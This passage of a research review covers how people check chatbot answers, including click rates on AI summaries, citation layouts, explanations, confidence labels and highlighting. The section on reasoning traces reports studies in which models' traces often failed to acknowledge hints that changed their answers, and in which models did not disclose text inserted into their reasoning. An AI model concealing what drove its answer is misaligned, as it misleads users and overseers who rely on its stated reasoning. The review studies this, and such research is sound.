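|---|---|---|
| Expression of uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion to verify the answer | 1.23 | 1.24 |
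| Web address | 1.73 | 1.86 |
| Partial refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Most features were about equally associated with checking and challenging replies. Uncertainty was the only one associated significantly more with checking than with challenging, and only by 6%. The difference rose to 26% in conversations that began with a request for technical help. When people were seeking information, refusals were associated more with challenging (2.93) than with checking (1.83). Displayed reasoning was associated more with challenging in ShareChat and more with checking in WildChat. The features poorly predicted what a user would do next, with an average AUROC of 0.55.

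Answers with web addresses drew more scrutiny, possibly because users who already doubted the chatbot were the ones who asked it for sources.

Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users checked or challenged answers at least 71% of the time. A user who had just questioned an answer was 25.5 percentage points more likely to question the next one, but most of that difference disappeared in comparisons of turns within the same conversation. In some conversations, users are sceptical throughout, much as most of Yazan and colleagues' participants either always opened web pages or never did.

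The 28.7% doesn't measure how often people verify answers, because the records contain no clicks and no searches outside the chat. A user who opened a source, found that it backed the answer and moved on would count as accepting. Checking outside the chat seems to be common. Users of Microsoft's Copilot interviewed for *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) often turned to an ordinary search engine to verify an answer. One said, "I'll go and look deeper in the traditional way, Google".

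"Checking" includes asking the same chatbot "Are you sure?", which is a weaker test than reading a source. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the labeling model's "checking" labels and 92% of its "challenging" labels, but nobody measured how many checking or challenging replies the model missed.

### How often people click

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 American adults who had agreed to be tracked. About 18% of their searches produced an AI summary, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources.

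| Next action after the results page | With AI summary | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% counts only clicks on the first three sources in each summary, so it misses anyone who expanded the list and chose a later one. Google also tends to show summaries for particular kinds of search, such as questions, where people might click less even without a summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same records and found that the differences in the last two rows remained after allowing for the form of the query and each person's habits. It still makes no causal claim, because nobody assigned the summaries at random.

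Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, randomly assigned whether people saw Google's AI Overviews. In January 2026, they recruited 1,065 Americans to install a browser extension for two weeks. For some participants, the extension removed the AI Overviews and moved the other results up to fill the space. Over 95% of the people in this group and the unchanged group either noticed no difference or weren't sure.

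When Google produced an AI overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people whose browser extension hid it. The gap was larger when the overview was at the top of the page (0.32 versus 0.60), and there was almost no difference when it was lower down (0.68 versus 0.69). This suggests that an answer's placement affects whether people visit other websites, although Google chooses the position, so the kind of search may explain part of the contrast.

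In a later summary of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that citations inside the overviews received about 8% of all clicks. If that means 8% of the 0.38 clicks per search, people clicked cited sources about 3 times per 100 searches, which is more than Pew found but still very few. People who kept the overviews were no more satisfied with Google than people who lost them.

A third group had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search. They made 0.36 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.52 for people using ordinary Google with overviews. Many dropped out or found ways around the extension, so this comparison is only suggestive.

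Clicks are an imperfect measure of checking. Someone may click to read more without doubting the summary, and someone looking up a film's running time has little reason to verify the answer. The experiment also didn't test whether people believed more false statements when they saw an overview.

Even people with a reason to check click on few sources. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without mentioning the references. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, with a hover rate of about 22% and a click rate of about 12%. Ding and colleagues' participants, who only had to rate their trust, inspected the links on 9.8% of the answers that included links.

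All nine chatbots placed some references in the text, but six also used a sidebar, five used a footer, and seven showed a preview when the cursor rested on a reference. Their answers also differed, as did the number of sources they cited, from about 2 per answer for DeepSeek to 10 for Claude. Comparing the chatbots therefore can't show which layout encourages checking, even with many more than 12 students.

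### Four ways to show the same sources

He and Liu (2026), in *Seeing to Think?*, changed the layout while keeping the same model behind it. They asked 372 people to write a short essay on a policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care. Participants got their information from a chatbot that searched the web. They had to exchange at least four messages with it and cite at least four sources. Each person used one of four layouts, assigned at random:

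- **Collapsible list:** small source badges in the text, and a button above the answer that opened the full list
- **Hover card:** badges that showed the source's title, website and a snippet when the cursor rested on them
- **Footer:** cards with the same details at the end of each answer
- **Aligned sidebar:** cards beside the answer, each level with its citation and visible without a click

| Layout | Times the cursor passed over a card | Source pages opened | Seconds spent reading them |
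|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsible list | 5.5 | 4.5 | 69 |
| Hover card | 6.2 | 1.2 | 23 |
| Footer | 26.0 | 2.2 | 41 |
| Aligned sidebar | 33.1 | 2.6 | 52 |

All figures are averages per person. The sidebar and footer appear to encourage the most exploration, but their cards were always on the page, so people could hover over them by accident while moving the cursor elsewhere. Opening a page is a clearer sign of interest, and people did so most often with the collapsible list, which showed the least. He and Liu suggest that deliberately opening something commits people to reading it. A simpler possibility is that the snippets in the other layouts answered some people's questions without a click.

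Participants in every group saw about 26 citations and put between five and six into their essays. The hover-card group therefore cited more than four times as many sources as it opened. A snippet may show that a page is on the right topic, but it often can't show whether the page supports a particular claim.

After adding a citation, people with hover cards often went straight back to their essay. People with the sidebar stopped writing to look over the sources more often, after 52% of their writing actions, compared with 32% for people with the collapsible list.

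People who used the footer added fewer citations after their fourth message, perhaps because the earlier sources were by then far up the page. But 226 of the 372 participants stopped at four messages, so the later figures come from a small group who chose to continue.

### When more citations help

To measure critical thinking, He and Liu had GPT-5.1 score the essays on skills such as combining sources, evaluating evidence and answering counterarguments. The sidebar's effect depended on how many citations the chatbot had shown. Their regression gives the predicted difference in overall score:

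sidebar score − collapsible-list score = −0.36 + 0.02 × number of citations

The sidebar essays score 0.16 lower than those from the other layout with 10 citations, and 0.16 higher with 26, the average in the experiment. The two layouts score the same at 18 citations, but the published coefficients are rounded, so the true point could be anywhere from about 14 to 24. He and Liu attribute this to the sidebar dividing people's attention when there are few sources, but saving them from having to remember the sources when there are many.

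The same calculation for how useful people found the chatbot gives a break-even point of about 35 citations. Between 18 and 35 citations, people may write better essays with the sidebar but find the chatbot less useful than they would with the list. A company that chose its layout by user ratings could reject the sidebar in conversations where it helps.

Hover cards had a narrower benefit. As the number of citations increased, people who used hover cards scored better on evaluating evidence than people who used the collapsible list. This fits the design of hover cards, which show one source at a time.

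These results are less certain than the random assignment of layouts suggests. The number of citations depended on what people asked and how long they continued, so curious people may have collected more citations and also made better use of a sidebar. The analysis tested many combinations of layout and skill, and some would probably look significant by chance. More importantly, the researchers planted no errors, so a better essay doesn't show that its writer could spot a false claim.

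Layout had no significant effect on trust. He and Liu conclude that designers can add features that slow people down without damaging trust. But the data don't show that the effect is zero, and a more demanding interface did lower trust in another experiment.

### Matching every claim to its evidence

Martin-Boyle and colleagues built *PaperTrail*, an interface for questions about scholarly papers. An ordinary citation leaves the reader to find the relevant passage and decide whether it supports the answer. PaperTrail does some of this work by using a language model to divide both the answer and the papers into single claims and match them. Clicking a claim in the answer highlights the matching claim from a paper, along with its evidence. Red cards show relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows how much of the relevant material the answer covered.

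The 26 participants were NASA scientists and engineers. They edited two drafts written by a language model, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of those papers against criticism. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and, for the other, an interface that linked sentences to passages in the papers. The researchers measured reliance by how much of the draft survived:

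reliance = 1 − (number of word edits ÷ number of words in the longer version)

A person who changed nothing would score 1.

| Average | Ordinary source links | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Reliance (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Confidence in the final text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Trust fell by 0.44 standard deviations. That fall and the fall in usability were statistically significant, but the changes in reliance and confidence were not. If each person's two reliance scores had a correlation of 0.5, the change in reliance could plausibly be anywhere from a fall of about 0.08 to a rise of about 0.12, so PaperTrail could have led people to rewrite a further 8% of the text without the experiment detecting it.

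Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest several reasons why people trusted the model less but kept as much of its text. Learning a complicated interface may have taken effort away from editing. Participants had about 20 minutes for each task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered. The researchers also suggest that PaperTrail may have raised some people's trust and lowered others', or that people trusted the interface to warn them of problems even as they trusted the model less.

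More generally, they argue that checking took more effort than it seemed to be worth. Participants never learned whether their edits had improved the text, so they could not tell when their doubts were justified.

Some people who left a draft unedited may have checked it carefully and found it accurate, but the measure of reliance doesn't separate them from people who didn't read it. One participant made no edits but asked questions to verify the responses. The researchers did not grade the edited texts, so they can't tell whether people removed unsupported claims or restored missing ones. They also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, mostly for rushing, entering gibberish or being held up by delays. Those excluded may include some who found checking most tiresome.

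### What a check costs

People have good reason not to check everything. Biswas and Lin draw on research that treats the search for evidence as a choice, in which people weigh the value of a check against the time and effort it takes. A simple version of this choice is

value of a check = chance the answer is wrong × chance the check reveals it × harm from accepting it

Suppose the employee asking about remote work thinks there is a 10% chance that the chatbot is wrong. Looking in the handbook would catch 80% of errors, and acting on a wrong answer would cause an hour of trouble. The check is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × 60, or about 5 minutes of the employee's time. Skipping it is sensible if finding the right line in a long handbook takes 10 minutes, but checking is worthwhile if a link opens the handbook at that line and reading it takes one minute. The same check would be worth about 5 seconds for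 a trivia question, where an error might waste a minute, and could be worth hours for a drug dose.

On this account, a 1% click rate doesn't necessarily mean people are careless, because many searches have low stakes. A layout can reduce the effort of checking by showing the relevant passage beside the claim, but it can't change the harm from an error. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) showed people mock-ups of such layouts, including one where clicking a citation opened a panel with excerpts from the cited page.

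A quicker check can also reveal less. If a hover card takes 5 seconds to read but exposes only one error in ten, its value to the employee falls from about 5 minutes to 36 seconds. The card is still worth the 5 seconds, unless reading it makes the employee feel no need to open the handbook. Similarly, a reader can spend time on a linked page that doesn't support the answer without learning whether the claim is true.

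The employee also has to guess the chance of an error, the first number in the formula, and the interface can influence that guess. A row of source links might make the answer look so reliable that the employee puts the chance at 2% instead of 10%, and then the check seems worth only one minute. Adding links could make checking easier but also make it seem less necessary. The experiment by He and Liu can't measure this effect, because every layout had links and every participant had to cite sources.

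A product can make people check sources, as Liao and Sundar did with their required button, but then people also spend time checking correct answers. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and each check takes a minute and reveals 80% of errors, checking everything takes 100 minutes and catches 8 errors, or 12.5 minutes per error. This saves time if a missed error wastes an hour, but not if it wastes 5 minutes.

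Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest showing plain links for simple questions and detailed evidence for complex or controversial ones. Another proposal, from He and Liu, is to switch between layouts as people work, with hover cards for quick drafting and a sidebar for review. Neither team has tested such an interface, and the software would have to recognise which questions need the detailed evidence.

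## Does showing the model's reasoning help readers catch errors?

Readers usually have to leave the chat window to check a source, but some products also show a reasoning trace inside it, in a panel with a name such as "Thinking". The trace is text presented as the model's working, and a reader could check it for false facts or steps that don't follow. Researchers have mostly tested shorter explanations. In the largest experiment, these made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations did less harm when they contained a contradiction that people could see.

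### What the thinking panel contains

A reasoning model writes both its reasoning and its answer as ordinary text. According to the August 2026 blog post *what is reasoning*, the model also writes markers that separate the two, and a program called a parser uses them to send each part to a different place. A product can then show the full reasoning, a summary written by another model, a short status message, or nothing.

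OpenAI does not provide the full reasoning of the models it hosts, according to its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, but people who run its downloadable gpt-oss models can see those models' reasoning. Developers using the hosted models get a summary only if they request one, according to documentation quoted in *Why Does Reasoning Summaries Do This?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. Vercel, which gives developers access to several companies' models, lists a summary option in a guide that uses GPT-6 Astra as its example.

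With Claude 5 and later models, Anthropic hides the thinking text from developers by default. Developers can request a summary or, through a feature still in testing in August 2026, short notes on what the model has just found and will do next. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 프롬프팅*, a Korean-language guide for developers, warns that without such updates, users may see nothing for several minutes while the model works.

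These settings control what developers receive, and developers then decide what their chat apps show. Two panels with the same label can therefore contain very different text.

### Does the trace show what produced the answer?

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Researchers can't read that process directly, so they plant an influence and look for it in the trace. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change, and a faithful trace should acknowledge it:

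faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

In 2025, Anthropic measured how often models' reasoning traces acknowledged hints that had changed their answers. The rate was 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these results and reports a similar test of 12 open models. Hints changed 10,276 answers, and the traces acknowledged the hints in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

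The higher figures don't show that traces have become more faithful. DeepSeek-R1's rate nearly doubled between the two tests, to 74.8%, and Young suggests the likely reasons are more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Scoring the same traces with a second method raised the overall rate to 82.6%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%.

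Some influences appeared in the traces much less often than others. Hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key were acknowledged 79.4% of the time, but those that cited a professor only 53.9% of the time. The rate was lowest, at 35.5%, for statements that the model had chosen the suggested option in an earlier conversation. Ordinary users are more likely to mention an expert's opinion or an earlier answer than a stolen answer key.

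Readers who see only the final answer would usually miss an influence that the full trace mentions. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. This is a good argument for showing traces, but a trace can mention a hint without stating that the hint decided the answer, and a summary could leave the mention out.

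*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which researchers inserted text into the models' reasoning. In one case, they inserted an instruction to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. As the title indicates, the inserted text changed the models' answers, and the models did not disclose this.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace may be incomplete rather than unfaithful when it leaves out an influence, because it compresses a great deal of computation into a few sentences. In many of their tests, replacing each trace that didn't mention the hint with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers, so those traces had affected the result. They also had three small models answer the same questions repeatedly. Given the professor's hint,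 one model had nearly a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, but the other two stayed below 50%.

The difference between an incomplete trace and an unfaithful one matters less to a reader, who normally sees only one trace. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^16. This reaches 90% when *p*, the chance that the reader's one trace mentions the hint, is only about 13%.

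An unfaithful explanation, one that doesn't describe how the model reached its answer, can still be useful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (whether people find an explanation understandable) and utility (whether it helps them achieve their goal). A correct calculation lets a reader confirm an answer even if the model reached it another way. Faithfulness matters more when a reader wants to know whether something improper, such as an advertiser's instruction, influenced the answer.

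### Thinking text that plays no part in the answer

Thinking text can improve people's impression of a chatbot even when it has no effect on the answer. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) asked 234 people in the United States to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to improve and a situation that had upset them. Two of the three groups saw a sentence or two of "thinking" for five seconds before the chatbot's advice. One version stressed empathy and the other expertise. GPT-4o wrote both the thinking text and the advice, with the same advice prompt for all three groups.

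| Average rating | Empathy text | Expertise text | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Perceived empathy (0–100) | 55.6 | 52.2 | 45.8 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

Compared with no text, the expertise text significantly raised ratings of understanding and trust, and the empathy text significantly raised ratings of empathy and warmth. Neither significantly changed ratings of competence. One person in the expertise group wrote that the text "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources", but the researchers had only asked GPT-4o to describe the chatbot's values and intentions.

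Only one of the four statements in the first rating was about trust, and the other three were about whether the chatbot understood the person. The group with no thinking text also had no five-second pause, which may explain part of the difference. Some people took the pause as a sign of careful thought, though one was "irritated because it took too long". The experiment had no right or wrong answers, so it tested whether the thinking text reassured people, not whether it helped them spot errors.

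### A wrong step in the working

In *Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 68 people asked a chatbot six factual questions and saw each answer with a rationale, a short step-by-step justification. Three of the rationales were correct and three contained a flaw. In the paper's example of a flawed rationale, the chatbot correctly answers that Miami is not on the American West Coast, but the rationale starts by placing Miami in California.

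The researchers also varied whether the rationale ended with a sentence expressing certainty, one expressing doubt, or neither. One group saw the rationale with the answer, another saw it after a short delay, and a third had to press a button to see it.

| Version | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rationale | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
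| Flawed rationale | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |
| Sentence expressing certainty | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| Neither sentence | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Sentence expressing doubt | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |
| Shown with the answer | 89% | 3.92 | 5.66 |
| Shown after a delay | 95% | 3.91 | 5.60 |
| Shown on demand | 88% | 4.03 | 5.59 |

A flaw in the rationale lowered acceptance by 8 points. Changing the last sentence from certain to doubtful lowered it by 12 points, although that sentence was unrelated to whether the rationale was correct.

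The timing of the rationale made no significant difference. But with about 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference in trust of around 0.4 points. It also can't show whether a rationale is better than none, because every group had access to one.

An answer could be correct even when its rationale was flawed. In the Miami example, anyone who rejected the answer because of the flaw rejected a correct answer. The 8-point drop is evidence that some people read the rationale, but in a case like this it amounts to under-reliance.

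### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Testing whether explanations help people catch errors requires wrong answers, and *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* includes many. In the first of its two studies, 16 people thought aloud while each using ChatGPT to answer three questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and people ended up agreeing with the wrong answer in 9 of them.

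The researchers then asked people to try again with follow-up prompts, such as a request for a step-by-step explanation. People gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Nine of the 16 people also believed ChatGPT's responses were at least partly accurate accounts of how it had reached its answers.

The second study was a preregistered experiment with 308 people and a fictional chatbot called Theta. Each person answered eight difficult two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Theta answered half of the questions wrong. It gave its answer alone, with a paragraph of explanation, with three links, or with both. ChatGPT had written explanations for both the right and the wrong answer to each question. People could open the links but were asked not to search elsewhere.

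The last two columns below are calculated from the acceptance rates. The final one assumes people would treat a more accurate chatbot the same way, which they might not.

| Theta's response | Accepted correct | Accepted wrong | Right decisions in 100, half of answers correct | Right decisions in 100, 80% of answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5 | 58.1 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7 | 66.0 |
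| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6 | 65.1 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5 | 68.5 |

When Theta gave only an answer, people accepted wrong answers more often than correct ones. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people got wrong without help.

Explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by about 5. The 6-point difference has a margin of error of about 9 points, so it is not good evidence that explanations helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. On average, people rated the justifications for correct and wrong answers about equally good (5.52 and 5.51 out of 7). Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question (28% of responses, down from 68%).

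Showing sources raised acceptance of correct answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10, widening the gap between them by 16 points, with a margin of error of about 10. Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of both correct answers (by 6.5 points) and wrong ones (by 8.7). On these figures, adding the explanation leads to more right decisions overall if more than about 57% of answers are correct, but people still accept more of the wrong ones.

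The links in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which readers can't count on in ordinary use. People opened at least one link on only 26% of the responses that had them, and 189 of the 308 people never opened any. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't and just under 20% when there were no links. Most people who opened a link still accepted the error. Those who were shown links but didn't open them did slightly better than people shown no links, a difference that checking can't explain but chance might.

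People were also more sceptical when an explanation contradicted itself. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil, for example, contained the claim that more than two-thirds of South America's population lived there, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of just under half. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictory explanations, 83% of those with consistent explanations and about 73% of those with no explanation, so a contradiction roughly cancelled out the persuasive effect of an explanation. But only three of the questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers had not planted the contradictions, so those questions may also have differed in other ways.

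### Evidence next to the explanation

People check more when the evidence is on the same page. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge eight claims with help from a fact-checking AI. The AI gave a verdict and a certainty score, and people could click to reveal the two documents it had used. Half of its verdicts were wrong. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and the third saw neither. Participants decided whether to use the verdict or do more research.

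| Explanation | Used correct verdicts | Used wrong verdicts | Opened all the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

Only three people never opened a document. In every group, people used correct verdicts 37 to 39 percentage points more often than wrong ones, while the largest such gap in the Theta experiment was 5 points. Easy access to the evidence may explain much of the difference, but the tasks also differed, because Warren and colleagues told people to evaluate the AI's verdicts and let them postpone a decision. They also had no comparison group without documents.

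The type of explanation had no significant effect on people's reliance, trust or confidence. But those who saw an explanation were less likely to open all the documents when checking. Some used the explanation to find mistakes. One wrote, "Sometimes by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic".

This null result doesn't contradict the Theta experiment. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, people used about 4 percentage points more wrong verdicts when the verdicts came with an explanation than when they didn't, with a margin of error of at least 8 points. Warren and colleagues could therefore have missed an increase as large as the 5 to 9 points in the Theta experiment. Sun, a co-author, reprints Warren and colleagues' experiment in a doctoral thesis submitted in July 2026, so the thesis is not a second null result.

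### Giving readers something to check

Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources and explanations have different effects because sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. On this account, an explanation helps when it contains something readers can test against another sentence, a simple calculation or a document. The population figures for Brazil happened to give readers something they could test.

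The Theta experiment allows a rough estimate of how often that would have to happen. If a share *c* of the explanations for wrong answers contradict themselves, then

share of wrong answers accepted = 83.3% − 13.6% × *c*

When shown no explanation, people accepted about 73.2% of wrong answers. By this formula, about three-quarters of the explanations for wrong answers would have to contradict themselves before explanations stopped leading people to accept more errors. In the experiment, only a quarter of them did. A model that writes more consistent explanations could make its remaining errors harder to notice.

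A full reasoning trace gives readers more steps to check, but it can take a long time to read. In Young's tests, the median length ranged from 827 to 3,818 tokens depending on the model, or roughly 600 to 2,900 words. Reading that much takes about 3 to 12 minutes per answer. A summary is quicker to read, but readers can catch a flawed step in it only if the summary includes that step. Extra length can also make people more confident without improving their judgement, as Steyvers and colleagues found with longer explanations.

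Some participants in Sun and colleagues' experiment wanted a summary they could expand into the full version. Others asked for separate steps, and one valued these because "I could see where the bad information was coming from". The experiment didn't test such a layout, and its rationales were only a few sentences long, so it is unclear whether readers would open the steps and find the errors in a full trace.

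## Do confidence labels, highlighting and warnings help readers judge better?

Designers have tried aids such as confidence labels, coloured highlights on doubtful phrases, and warnings that the assistant can make mistakes, which are much quicker to read than a full reasoning trace. These aids help readers tell right answers from wrong ones only if they lower belief in wrong answers more than in right ones. Few experiments have measured belief in both, and those that did found small or inconsistent benefits.

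### What people think "85% confident" means

People say they want to know when a chatbot is unsure. In a May 2025 survey for *When Should I Trust This?*, 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly rated how important this was for different subjects. It was important to 79% for health advice, 77% for legal matters, 72% for financial decisions and 42% for games and role-play.

Nearly 95% of respondents said they checked chatbot answers some of the time, mostly by searching online or reviewing the sources. One of the least common methods was asking the chatbot how confident it was. About 79% were at least moderately confident that they could judge an answer's accuracy themselves.

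The same researchers interviewed eight chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of answers about a medicine, some marked with a confidence of 85%. All eight wanted to see the chatbot's confidence, but they gave the number different meanings:

- the chance that the answer is correct
- the share of the answer that is correct
- the share of the answer that comes from the cited source
- a sign that the chatbot has already checked the answer

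Several people switched between meanings during one interview. Suppose an answer containing 20 statements has a confidence label of 85%. Someone who reads this as the chance that the answer is correct expects all 20 statements to be right in 85 of every 100 such answers. Someone who reads it as the share of statements that are correct expects three of the 20 to be wrong every time. A reader who thinks it measures agreement with the source learns nothing from it about whether the source is right.

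The last meaning is the riskiest, because readers then see no reason to check the answer themselves. One interviewee said of a very confident answer, "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

A short explanation beside the confidence score could clarify what it means, as the researchers suggest. It would not make the score accurate, and the confidence levels that models give are often unreliable.

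### A label on a single answer

In June 2025 the researchers ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, a physics problem, or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half the answers were wrong. The wrong plant answer advised watering every day, and the wrong physics answer multiplied force by mass instead of dividing.

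Some people saw only the answer. Others also saw a small label reading "high" or "low" confidence, the same message in a chat bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or source icons with a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". The researchers chose between high and low confidence at random, so the marks were no guide to whether an answer was right. These are the ratings from people who saw a confidence mark of any kind:

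| Answer | Perceived accuracy (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Marked as high confidence | 3.77 |
| Marked as low confidence | 3.62 |
| Actually correct | 3.77 |
| Actually wrong | 3.62 |

A randomly assigned confidence mark affected people's belief in an answer as much as whether the answer was correct. Including the people who saw no mark hardly changes the effect of correctness (correct answers scored 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63). The mark had a similar effect on correct and wrong answers, although the experiment could have missed a difference of about 0.1 points. A wrong answer marked "high" and a correct one marked "low" would therefore both score about 3.7.

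Because the effect is so small, even a perfect label might not help much. If every correct answer had a high mark and every wrong one a low mark, the gap in perceived accuracy between them would roughly double, from 0.15 to 0.3 points. Assuming ratings follow a bell curve, readers' AUROC would rise only from about 0.55 to 0.60. People might learn to rely on a label that was repeatedly right, but nobody in this experiment saw more than one label.

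The form of the indicator made little difference. Most interviewees had preferred percentages to words because percentages seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust, significantly lower than plain labels and source icons did. These averages combine results for high and low marks, so they show how people react to each format in general, not how well it warns them.

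The researchers then told everyone whether the answer had been right, and the differences between formats disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points for correct answers and fell by 1.42 for wrong ones. Overall, average trust fell more among people who had seen a high-confidence mark (0.57 points) than a low-confidence one (0.41). The researchers suggest that people judge a confident error especially harshly. Part of the difference may also arise because people who had seen a high mark probably started with more trust to lose. In ordinary use, nobody tells readers whether an answer was right, so their first impression often lasts.

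People rated the medical answers as less accurate than the others regardless of the display. The paper suggests that confidence marks were also less effective for medical questions, but in its analysis of perceived accuracy, the effect of the marks did not differ significantly between topics.

### Colour-coding an answer

One label for a whole answer can't show which part to doubt. In *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025), 208 IBM employees took part in two experiments on highlighting doubtful text. In the first, they read an answer about films featuring Beyoncé, roughly half of it false, next to a source text they were told to treat as accurate. They rated the plain answer, then saw versions coloured from red for false to green for true. The second experiment used a medical question and a question about workplace policy.

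The most popular version coloured every phrase:

| Average rating (1–7) | Plain answer | Every phrase coloured |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, first experiment | 2.63 | 3.31 |
| Trust, second experiment | 2.75 | 3.67 |
| Ease of checking, first experiment | 4.29 | 4.74 |
| Ease of checking, second experiment | 4.81 | 5.03 |

All the differences were significant except the last. In the second experiment, colouring single terms instead of phrases and adding a numerical score to each term made the answers (rated 3.57) significantly harder to check than the plain version. One participant complained that the numbers made the text hard to read.

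The paper recommends highlighting as a way to increase trust, but the highlighted answers contained just as many errors. The extra trust may still be justified, because people were asked about the AI system, and a system that marks its own errors deserves more trust than one that leaves them unmarked. It would be bad if people also became more willing to believe the parts in red, but the experiments did not measure belief in individual phrases.

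Average trust is a poor goal because it can stay the same while readers get better at telling true statements from false ones. Suppose an answer has five true statements and five false ones, and a reader gives each a 50% chance of being true. Good highlighting might raise that to 90% for the true statements and lower it to 10% for the false ones. The reader can now separate them almost perfectly, but average trust is still 50%.

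The researchers also looked at people who had initially rated the plain answer as fairly accurate (17 in the first experiment and 13 in the second). Their trust fell when they saw the colours, while everyone else's rose. According to Do and colleagues, this suggests that highlighting can adjust trust in the right direction. However, people with unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the average when they rate something again, so some of the change could have happened without the colours.

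### When highlighting lowers trust

*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested confidence highlighting in an experiment with 4,927 people representative of American adults. They read answers from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Some saw orange highlights that supposedly marked low-confidence text, and others saw both orange and green highlights, with green for high confidence. Both versions made people less willing to trust and share the information.

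Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the confidence shown is high or low. Their design doesn't quite support this, because the version with green highlights also had orange ones. A page highlighted entirely in green might have raised trust.

The two sets of results can both be right. The IBM employees had a source text beside the answer, so they could see that the colours were accurate, and they had already read the same errors unmarked. In the larger experiment, the colours were unrelated to the quality of the information, and people made no side-by-side comparisons. Readers may credit a system for finding errors they can see, but become warier when it marks doubts they can't check.

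The larger experiment also tested reference links, which raised trust by about the same amount whether they were valid or made up. This is stronger evidence that bad links raise trust than the earlier citation experiment could give.

Highlights can also mark the parts of an answer that are supposedly well supported. In *HoT* (2025), a model highlights facts in the question and the places where its answer uses them. The paper warns that these highlights may lead people to accept wrong answers, and proposes having a second model rate each highlight and fading those with low ratings.

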